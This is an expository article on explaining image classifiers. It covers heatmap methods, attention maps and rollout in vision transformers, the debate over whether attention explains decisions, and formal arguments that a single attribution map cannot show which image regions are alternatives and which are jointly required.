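# Single Attention Maps as Explanations of Image Classifiers, and Methods That Use Several Maps

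## Image classifiers, heatmaps and masked images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category, such as a species of bird or a type of vehicle, from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers from millions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can read the reason for a particular answer directly from those numbers, so researchers have developed ways to explain single decisions. The most common is the heatmap, a coloured overlay that gives each part of the picture one score for its importance to the decision.

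*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a difficulty with heatmaps using a photograph that a network classifies as a goldfinch. Two standard heatmaps each mark one area of the photograph, which suggests that the classification depended on that area. The researchers then searched the photograph for other regions that would produce the same classification. They found three, and the network classified each one on its own as a goldfinch with high confidence.

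A heatmap with one marked area may correctly mark an area that matters. But a reader who covered that area and expected the classifier's answer to change could easily be wrong, because other regions are enough for the same answer. Shitole and colleagues conclude that a single map gives an incomplete understanding of a decision. One of them, Fuxin Li, had earlier helped to develop I-GOS, a well-known technique for making single heatmaps.

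### From picture to probabilities

Formally, a classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $I$ and returns one probability for each class. The network first computes a raw score $s_c$ for every class $c$. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$f_c(I) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The probability $f_c(I)$ is the classifier's confidence in class $c$, and the classifier's decision is the class with the highest confidence. Since the probabilities sum to 1, confidence in "goldfinch" can fall either because the goldfinch score fell or because another bird's score rose.

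Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Classifiers vary widely in accuracy on its test images. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) covers 40 classifiers, each from a different design family, with accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, which produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. The values are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply further filters to these grids, which become coarser towards the end of the network. The goldfinch network is a convolutional network of the VGG design, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. VGG networks have 16 to 19 layers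 and use filters of only 3 by 3 pixels.

A vision transformer, the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the picture into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and processes these lists much as a language model processes words. The network processes one extra item, the classification token, along with the squares and computes its decision from the token's final state. In every layer, an operation called self-attention can combine information from any two squares, however far apart, whereas a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring positions.

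Transformers at first needed far more training data than convolutional networks to do well, because nothing in their design favours nearby pixels. The two types now reach similar accuracy. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) report 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet for their mid-sized transformer, against 83.8% for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network of about the same size.

### Hiding part of a picture

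The most direct way to find out what a decision depends on is to hide part of the picture and run the classifier again. Researchers usually do this on a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, and each cell of the grid is a patch. On a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch measures 32 by 32 pixels and covers about 2% of the image. (The squares inside a vision transformer are often smaller, at 16 by 16 pixels, so that four of them fit into one such patch.)

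A coarse grid limits the number of possible experiments. There are $2^{49}$ ways of showing or hiding 49 patches, or about 560 trillion, which is too many to try but few enough for a clever search. With 50,176 separate pixels, there are too many for any search. Tiny changes to scattered pixels can also swing a network's confidence for reasons unrelated to anything visible in the picture.

Something has to fill the hidden parts, because a network normally expects a full grid of pixels. The filler is the baseline, typically plain black or grey, random noise, or a heavily blurred copy of the same picture. A mask $M$ holds a 1 for every pixel to keep and a 0 for every pixel to replace. With $\tilde{I}$ for the baseline and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the masked image is

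$$\Phi(I, M) = I \odot M + \tilde{I} \odot (1 - M)$$

To show the classifier only three patches, an experimenter sets $M$ to 1 on those patches and 0 on the other 46, then computes $f_c(\Phi(I, M))$. Values of $M$ between 0 and 1 blend the image with the baseline.

The baseline should contain no evidence for the class. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, a retrospective on the work of the Oregon State University group behind I-GOS, Li (2021) warns that some earlier studies blurred images too lightly and left the classifier with usable information. His group therefore checks that the classifier's confidence on the blurred image alone is close to zero. Every baseline also has side effects. For example, a network may classify an oval region on a blank canvas as a balloon.

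The goldfinch finding is a result of this kind. It consists of the network's outputs for three masked pictures. Unlike a heatmap, it can be interpreted without relying on one of the differing theories of what "importance" means.

### How heatmaps are made

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works from inside a convolutional network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, where the grid still corresponds to places in the picture but the filters respond to complex things such as parts of objects. They compute the gradient of the raw class score, that is, how much the score would change with a slight increase in each number in the grid. Averaging the gradient over all positions of one feature map gives that map a weight $\alpha_k^c$. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature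 maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The heatmap has the same resolution as the layer it comes from, 14 by 14 cells for VGG, and software enlarges it to the size of the picture. The method is fast because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It is still used a decade later, for example on the mammography classifiers that *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) examines.

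A single map of this kind can be very useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, but its accuracy on new pictures was only 82%. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%.

I-GOS (integrated-gradients optimized saliency) treats the heatmap as a mask and searches for the best one. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, build on an earlier method by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, which looks for the mask that minimises

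$$f_c(\Phi(I, M)) + \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \, \mathrm{TV}(M)$$

Here $f_c$ is usually the raw class score. The first term rewards a mask that lowers this score. The second penalises hiding a lot of the picture, and the third, called total variation, penalises ragged masks. The solution is roughly the smallest smooth area whose removal lowers the score the most.

A search guided by ordinary gradients, which describe only the effect of tiny changes, often gets stuck at a mediocre mask. Qi and colleagues know in advance that the score is lowest at the baseline, where everything is hidden. At each step, they average the gradient over about 20 points on the path from the current mask to the one that hides everything, then move in the direction of that average. Their search takes 10 to 20 steps, while the older method took hundreds.

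I-GOS can also produce much finer maps than Grad-CAM. Li describes a case in which researchers applied a refined version, iGOS++, to a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Some of the heatmaps centred on characters printed in the corner of the image, whereas Grad-CAM, with its coarse grid, had vaguely highlighted the chest. When the researchers blurred the chest and left only a character sharp, the network still classified the image as COVID-19.

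RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) needs no access to the inside of the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate thousands of random 7 by 7 masks, each cell on or off with equal chance, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the picture and shift each by a random amount. They run the classifier on every masked picture and average the masks, giving more weight to those that left confidence high. A pixel's score estimates

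$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f_c(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\,]$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's score as the mean prediction over the masks that show that pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for a VGG network and 8,000 for ResNet50, a deeper convolutional network. Using so many masks makes the method slow, but they are still a small sample of the possible masks, so some maps are noisy. The method can still help explain puzzling predictions. For example, ResNet50 predicted "cow" as well as "sheep" for a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

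A high score in Grad-CAM means that features at that location raise the class score. In I-GOS, it means that hiding the area greatly reduces the classifier's confidence, and in RISE, that confidence is high on average when the pixel is visible. Two heatmaps of the same decision can therefore disagree even when both methods work as intended.

### Two meanings of "attention map"

Papers on convolutional networks call these pictures saliency maps, importance maps and attribution maps, among other names. They also often call them attention maps, as Shitole and colleagues do, although a VGG network has no mechanism called attention. *Grad-CAM* uses "attention maps" for the output of competing heatmap methods and "human attention maps" for records of where people looked in a picture.

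In a transformer the word has a technical sense. For each square, and for the classification token, every self-attention layer computes a query $q$ and a key $k$, both lists of $d$ numbers. The attention weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$$

sets how much item $i$ draws on item $j$ in that layer. These weights are part of the computation itself, and the network produces them whether or not anyone wants an explanation. They are also numerous. The smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers with 12 parallel sets of weights in each. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in 16-pixel squares there are 197 items, and so about 5.6 million attention weights.

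In the strict sense, an attention map shows some of a transformer's attention weights, commonly those the classification token gives to each square of the image. Wang and colleagues show such maps for their own transformer and an older one, and find that theirs puts less stray weight on the background. A RISE heatmap for the same transformer would show how the output responds to masking. Calling it a "heatmap" avoids confusing the two and reserves "attention" for the transformer's weights.

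### Faithful and plausible explanations

People may find a heatmap convincing even when it misrepresents how the classifier works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. The paper is about language software, but its terms have spread to image research.

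Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used several methods to make heatmaps for a trained network and a photograph of a junco, a small bird. They then replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made the heatmaps again at each stage. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method that traces gradients back to single pixels and discards the negative ones along the way, hardly changed and still showed a crisp outline of the bird after all the learned numbers had been replaced. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that draws outlines without using any information about classes. Such a map is plausible, since a person would expect to see a bird's outline, but it cannot be explaining what the network learned. Grad-CAM's maps did change, which rules out this particular failure,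 though a map can depend on the network and still misrepresent it.

Researchers disagree about whether plausibility or faithfulness should come first. *There is More to Attention* (2025) measures explanations of vision transformers against records of where people looked, and argues that plausibility should take precedence because people will read the maps. Jacovi and Goldberg object to any use of human judgement in testing faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road, a map that marks the road is correct, but a comparison with a human outline of the car would count it as an error. That example seems decisive for anyone who wants to know what a classifier's output depends on.

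Every readable heatmap leaves something out, because a fully faithful explanation would be the whole description of the network, which, as Selvaraju and colleagues note, nobody could take in. It is less clear how much a heatmap may leave out. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a 2026 case study on breast MRI, requires an explanation to identify all image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. The goldfinch example shows how demanding it is to identify all of them, since neither heatmap singles out the three extra regions, even though each is enough for the answer when the rest of the picture is hidden.

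## Whether a transformer's attention weights show what its decision rests on

Attention maps are attractive as explanations because they show part of a vision transformer's own computation and take almost no extra compute to produce. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail, notes that people still widely use attention maps for debugging, despite years of argument over whether they explain anything.

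### Reading a map off the network

The simplest map, known as raw attention, uses only the last layer. In the 12-layer model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, that layer has 12 parallel sets of attention weights, called heads. In each head, the classification token has one weight for each of the picture's 196 squares. Averaging these weights across the heads gives 196 numbers, which software arranges in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges.

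By the last layer, however, the numbers that began as a description of one square have already absorbed information from many others. A high weight on a square of sky may bring in information about a bird elsewhere in the picture. To trace the weights back to the original input, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout. For each layer $l$, they average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix $W^{(l)}$, mix it half and half with the identity matrix $I$, and multiply the results through the $L$ layers:

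$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix represents the skip connection, which adds each item's input values to the output of the attention operation. The map comes from the classification token's row of $R$.

Consider a network with two layers and three items: the classification token, a square showing a bird and a square showing sky. In the first layer, every item draws 0.2 from the classification token, 0.6 from the bird and 0.2 from the sky. Mixing with the identity gives

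$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, the classification token draws 0.2 from itself, 0.2 from the bird and 0.6 from the sky, so its row of $A^{(2)}$ is $(0.6, 0.1, 0.3)$. Multiplying this row by $A^{(1)}$ gives $(0.40, 0.35, 0.25)$. Raw attention gives the sky three times as much weight as the bird, but rollout gives the bird more weight than the sky, because much of the information in the sky square came from the bird.

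Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the network's confidence changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these changes averaged 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage nearly disappeared on DistilBERT, a larger pre-trained model, where the correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

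### What the weights leave out

An attention weight sets how much one item draws on another, but not what it receives. Each item $j$ also has a value vector $v_j$, a list of numbers computed from its current state, and a head's output for item $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

A large attention weight on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the output, and two large contributions can cancel. Raw attention and rollout do not account for either effect because neither uses the value vectors. Rollout's equal split between attention and the skip connection is a simplification that also ignores magnitude, since in a real network one may be much larger than the other.

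Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which transforms every item separately and which both maps ignore. Nor does either map depend on the class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, rollout gives the same map whether the question is "why dog?" or "why cat?", as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out. They add that it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. (Mondal and Jagtap also fault rollout for ignoring skip connections, which is a mistake, since the identity matrix is there to represent them.)

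A more modest reading avoids some of these objections. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for the propagation that rollout encodes, not for how the network's internal states change. On this reading, a rollout map describes routes through the network, and whether the decision depends on those routes still has to be tested.

### The dispute over "attention is not explanation"

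The best-known argument on this subject is about software that processes language. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which processes text word by word.

One test of whether attention weights explain a prediction is whether they agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients and with the change in output after removing each word, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the correlation was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for word removal. On messages about baseball and hockey, it was between 0.05 and 0.14. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

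The other premise is that if a prediction rests on the highlighted words, highlighting different words should change it. Jain and Wallace held the rest of the network fixed and either shuffled the attention weights or searched for the most different weights that left the output nearly unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the weights found by the search emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 in both cases. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so a heatmap of either set of weights would mislead. One exception was hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes, where a few words are strong indicators and changing the weights did change the output.

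Replying in *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the experiments on agreement but reject the argument from alternative weights. They point out that a trained part of the network computes the weights, and that the rest of the network learned alongside it. Overwriting the weights for one text at a time can produce combinations that no trained network would produce. They also hold that attention offers one explanation but not the only one, so finding a second does not refute the first.

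To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to reproduce the original predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, although the weights could not change as much as in Jain and Wallace's search without affecting the predictions. They then gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.905 with the ordinary learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The alternatives were also much worse on two of the other three datasets, but did just as well on the third, which concerned anaemia.

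These results undermine the claim that the alternative weights are equally good explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter still concede that networks with such weights exist, and that this should worry anyone who expects attention to give the one faithful account of a decision. Their reply also does not refute the evidence on agreement, which matters more for faithfulness because it includes a direct test of whether removing a highly weighted word changes the output. Jain and Wallace caution that neither gradients nor word removal is a perfect standard. They also accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, in which case they think a model should highlight all of them, which is hard to do with a single map.

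Neither study used images or a transformer, so their numbers do not apply to vision transformers. Jain and Wallace's concern about mixing is still relevant. They suspected that agreement was poor because the recurrent network had blended the words before the attention layer weighted them, and a vision transformer blends its squares in every layer. The experiment with alternative weights is harder to transfer because a 12-layer vision transformer has 144 sets of weights instead of one, and overwriting those in an early layer changes the queries and keys, and hence the weights, in all later layers. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about uniqueness applies to images unchanged, since it concerns what counts as an explanation.

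### High weights on empty background

Attention maps of large vision transformers often show isolated bright spots on plain background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these spots to a small group of tokens, the vectors that represent square patches of the image. In the largest version of DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels, about 2% of the tokens had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the rest. These tokens mostly came from patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours. Similar spots appeared in DeiT-III, trained on labelled images, and OpenCLIP, trained on images with captions, but not in the original DINO.

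To test what these tokens contain, the researchers then trained simple classifiers on one token per picture, chosen at random from either the high-norm or the ordinary ones. When the task was to name aircraft models, classifiers reached 79.1% accuracy with high-norm tokens and 17.1% with ordinary tokens. High-norm tokens were less useful for predicting their own position in the picture, with 22.8% accuracy against 41.7%. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained networks reuse the tokens of uninformative squares to store information about the whole image.

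A bright spot on empty sky in an attention map may mark where the network stores information about the aeroplane, and a reader could easily conclude by mistake that the decision depends on the sky.

Darcet and colleagues removed the visible spots by training the network with extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the picture. One register was enough, but they used four. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 84.7% for DeiT-III and rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2. They also ran LOST, which finds objects using a network's internal features. With registers, its score on one standard collection of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III, but fell slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1.

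*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) imitates registers without retraining by identifying the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and editing their activity in an already trained network. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines these tokens across several designs. It counts the top 2% of tokens by norm in each model as outliers, so it finds outliers even in a model whose norms are all similar.

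Registers make attention maps cleaner, but the experiments do not show that hiding the remaining bright squares would change the decision. Some of the classification token's attention may now go to the registers, and a map of the picture cannot show that attention.

### Adding the class to the map

Several methods make attention maps specific to a class by weighting the attention with gradients. Chefer and colleagues combine gradients with relevance propagation. They assign a relevance of 1 to the class in question and pass it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs according to their contributions, so that the total stays the same. This takes in the feed-forward layers and the value vectors. With $\Gamma^{(l)}$ for the relevance of the attention weights in layer $l$, and $\nabla A^{(l)}$ here for the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights,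 each layer contributes

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\nabla A^{(l)} \odot \Gamma^{(l)}\right)^+\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads and $+$ sets negative values to zero. Multiplying these matrices through the layers, as in rollout, gives the map.

Chefer and colleagues tested their method on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They hid between 10% and 90% of the pixels, most important first, and averaged the accuracy that remained, so a lower score is better. Raw attention scored 24.0, rollout 20.1 and their method 17.0. When they hid the least important pixels first, where a higher score is better, the scores were 45.6, 53.1 and 54.2. The improvement over rollout on these masking tests is real but fairly small. The gain was larger when they compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects, where the overlap rose from 55.4% to 62.0%, but that comparison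 measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

A simpler method, SAW, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient before applying rollout. *There is More to Attention* adds a statistical filter. It rolls out each head separately, keeps only values well above that head's average, and then combines the heads. The deletion score is the average confidence left as pixels are removed in order of importance, so lower is better. On photographs of Mexican buildings, plain rollout scored 0.345, the filter alone 0.323, SAW 0.296, and the filter with gradients 0.282. Most of the improvement seems to come from the gradients. The method of Chefer and colleagues scored 0.325 and Grad-CAM 0.414. Standard deviations across pictures were about 0.15 to 0.18, so the order of methods with similar scores is uncertain.

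### An audit that favours rollout, with conditions

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) suggest in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that a heatmap method works best when it uses the parts of a network that carry information to the network's decision. They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns in wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon disc have failed. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny, a plain vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for Swin-Tiny and two convolutional networks. Swin-Tiny is also a transformer, but it computes attention within small windows and has no classification token, so rollout does not apply to it.

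Over three training runs and 594 test images per network, rollout on ViT-Tiny achieved a deletion score of 0.211, compared with 0.432 to 0.525 for the Grad-CAM pairings. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four classifiers, but the ranking by deletion score held on the 140 images that all four classified correctly.

Different networks are hard to compare because their confidence can respond differently to the same masking. A comparison within ViT-Tiny is more informative. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as removing pixels in random order (0.480), while last-layer attention scored 0.367 and rollout 0.211. On this task, attention weights located pixels that mattered, and following them through all the layers helped considerably.

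The result depends on how the test removes pixels. Jia and colleagues first set them to zero, which in a wafer map means background. They then repeated the test, blurring the pixels instead. Finally, they ran it on MVTec AD, a collection of colour photographs of products and materials, again setting pixels to zero. The table gives deletion scores from one training run per network.

| Network and method | Wafer maps, zero | Wafer maps, blur | Product photographs, zero |
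|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

On the photographs, rollout had the worst deletion score but the best overlap with the actual defects, 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for the others. A person checking the maps by eye might well have preferred rollout's, although it was the least faithful by the deletion test. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact defect leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise, which would worsen the deletion score of a map that marks the defect precisely.

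RISE, which does not use the network's internals, scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on the wafer maps for all four networks, far better than rollout. But RISE needed 4,000 runs of the network per image, so Jia and colleagues recommend rollout for plain transformers when speed matters, and RISE as a check.

### An audit in which the maps failed

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested vision-language models, which write answers to questions about an image, on chest X-rays. They mainly studied MedGemma-4B, in its original form and two fine-tuned versions, but also tested models from other families. They compared the models' attention maps with boxes drawn by radiologists on 637 images and with finer outlines on 643 images. In a third test, they hid each square of an image in turn and recorded the effect on the answer. Every vision-language model failed at least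 one of the three tests.

In the original MedGemma, attention covered the radiologists' boxes less well than boxes that the researchers had shifted or placed at random. The correlation between a square's attention and the effect of hiding it was −0.098 in this model and −0.050 and −0.168 in the fine-tuned versions, so squares with more attention tended to matter slightly less. Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, had a similar correlation of −0.117. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its answers depended little on any part of the image that a map could highlight.

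More elaborate maps did not solve the problem. When the researchers counted changes in the answer's margin in either direction, the correlations for MedGemma ran from −0.18 to −0.26 for rollout and from −0.19 to −0.26 for attention multiplied by gradients. Integrated gradients, which does not use attention weights as its scores, did no better, at −0.21 to −0.28, so the problem is not confined to attention.

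As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan applied Grad-CAM to two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, and they report that both passed. The contrast with vision-language models is less sharp than this suggests, because 20.9% of one classifier's map fell inside the radiologists' outlines, compared with 21.4% for the best vision-language model.

The audit is also weaker evidence about image classifiers than about models that write answers, because it measured attention from the last word of the text to the image, averaged over several middle layers, rather than from a classification token. Hiding one square at a time can miss evidence that appears in several places. On a second collection of X-rays, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were slightly positive (0.053 to 0.061), but still far too weak for a reader to infer from a bright square that hiding it would change the answer.

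## Why one heatmap cannot tell alternatives from joint requirements

Other methods that give each region a single score have a problem related to the weakness of hiding one square at a time, even when only two patches in the picture are relevant.

### Two classifiers with the same map

Classifier A outputs 1, meaning "yes", if at least one of the two patches is visible. Classifier B outputs 1 if both are visible. Otherwise, each outputs 0. The patches are alternatives for A and joint requirements for B, but both classifiers output 1 for the full picture.

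A standard way to divide that output between the patches is the Shapley value, which goes back to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on games with several players. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, write $N$ for the set of all $d$ inputs and $v(S)$ for the prediction when only those in the subset $S$ are present. For an image, $v(S)$ can be the classifier's output when the baseline replaces every patch outside $S$. The Shapley value of patch $i$ is

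$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket measures how much the output rises when patch $i$ joins the patches already visible. The fractions turn the sum into an average over all the orders in which someone could reveal the patches. Two patches have only two orders, so the formula for patch 1 becomes

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

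For A this is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and for B it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Patch 2 gets the same values. With A, all the credit goes to whichever patch appears first, and with B to whichever appears second. Each patch is first in one order and second in the other, so its average credit is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ in both cases.

The two maps are identical, yet hiding one patch changes B's output to 0 and leaves A's at 1. The same map also fits a classifier C whose output increases by ½ for each visible patch.

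A simpler method removes one patch at a time from the full picture and records the drop in output. For B, each drop is 1. For A, each drop is 0, because the other patch is still there. A reader of A's map would conclude that neither patch matters, although A outputs 1 only because of them.

| | A (either patch) | B (both patches) | C (half for each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both patches visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
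| Output with one patch visible | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Output with neither visible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each patch | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Drop when removing one patch | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Rise when revealing one patch alone | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| RISE score of each patch | 1 | ½ | ¾ |

The RISE scores differ between the classifiers, but plotting software commonly rescales each heatmap's colours to that map's range of scores, which would make the three maps look the same.

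I-GOS and similar methods search for a mask instead of scoring each patch separately. The mask must hide both patches to bring A's output down to 0, but hiding one is enough for B. A search for the smallest area that suffices on its own gives the opposite result, marking one patch for A and both for B. A map that marks both patches can therefore mean that either is enough or that both are needed, depending on what the search was for.

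### The argument and its premises

The general argument against single heatmaps has three premises: a heatmap gives each region one score, some decisions depend on which regions are visible together, and an explanation should let a reader predict what happens when something covers part of the picture. If all three are true, a single heatmap does not adequately explain those decisions.

A heatmap has one score per region, so a defender of heatmaps could propose showing two. In the table, the map from removing single patches and the map from revealing them together distinguish A, B and C.

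This remedy fails with four patches. Suppose that a photograph shows two birds, and that the patches contain the left bird's head, the left bird's tail, the right bird's head and the right bird's tail. Classifier D outputs 1 if it receives the head and tail of the same bird. Classifier E outputs 1 if it receives both heads or both tails. In both cases, every patch has a Shapley value of ¼, removing any one patch changes nothing, and revealing any one patch alone achieves nothing. All these maps are the same for D and E. But if someone covers the left bird, D still outputs 1 and E outputs 0. The missing information concerns which patches work together, and scores for single patches do not contain it. (Scores for pairs of patches can supply it, and can also separate A from B.)

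Experiments can test whether real classifiers depend on combinations of patches. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, divided images into a grid and selected every second patch in every second row, about a quarter of the picture. They replaced each selected patch with its average colour, first one at a time and then all at once. If patches contribute independently to the raw class score, the individual changes add up to the joint change.

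For VGG-16, they found few interactions between parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, so the premise seems to hold more for modern classifiers than for the VGG networks in which Shitole and colleagues found their goldfinch regions. However, the measure was a correlation, which can be high even if the joint change is consistently smaller than the sum of the individual changes.

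The most contestable premise is that an explanation should predict the effect of hiding parts of the image. A Shapley value divides credit, and an equal split is reasonable for both A and B because the two patches play the same role in each. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each method rests on its own assumptions about what importance means. On that view, the Shapley map still serves its purpose of dividing credit.

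Another objection is that masked pictures are unnatural. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that an explanation should not depend on how a model behaves on inputs unlike real data. They discuss tabular data, but the concern also applies to a photograph mostly masked in grey.

Li, however, considers predicting the network's behaviour central to understanding it, and Rawal and colleagues also cite user research that supports this aim. People tend to read a heatmap as a prediction that the answer would change without the bright region. Occlusion also occurs in ordinary photographs, where trees and other vehicles hide parts of buses. A heatmap that only divides credit among regions may be legitimate, but its readers need to know that a bright region does not imply that the answer would change without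 it.

### A theorem about heatmaps

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved a more formal limit. Their theorem concerns piecewise-linear functions, which include many standard networks. Such a function divides the space of possible images into regions, and within each region the output is

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ lists the $D$ input values, $w$ holds one weight for each of them, and the bias $b$ is a constant. The weights and bias can change from region to region.

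Srinivas and Fleuret's theorem shows that no heatmap method can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness, two properties people want from a heatmap, for piecewise-linear functions in general. Weak dependence means that within one region the heatmap depends only on $w$ and $b$, so it stays the same as long as the output responds to changes in the same way. Completeness means that anyone who has the heatmap and the image can recover the output. In a more general version, they can recover the difference between the outputs for the image and a baseline image, given heatmaps of both.

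The proof relies on the fact that, within a region, the weights and bias make up $D+1$ numbers, but a heatmap has only $D$ scores. With weak dependence, two different functions must therefore share a heatmap. For example, $2x$ and $2x+5$ both have a gradient of 2. Their outputs differ, so no formula can recover both from the same heatmap and image. The proof also assumes that the heatmap varies continuously with the parameters. Without this assumption, a contrived code could pack $D+1$ real numbers into $D$, although people could not read it as a picture.

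The obstacle disappears for piecewise-linear networks without bias terms. It also disappears when the heatmap only has to account for the difference from a baseline that lies in the same linear region as the image, because the bias then cancels.

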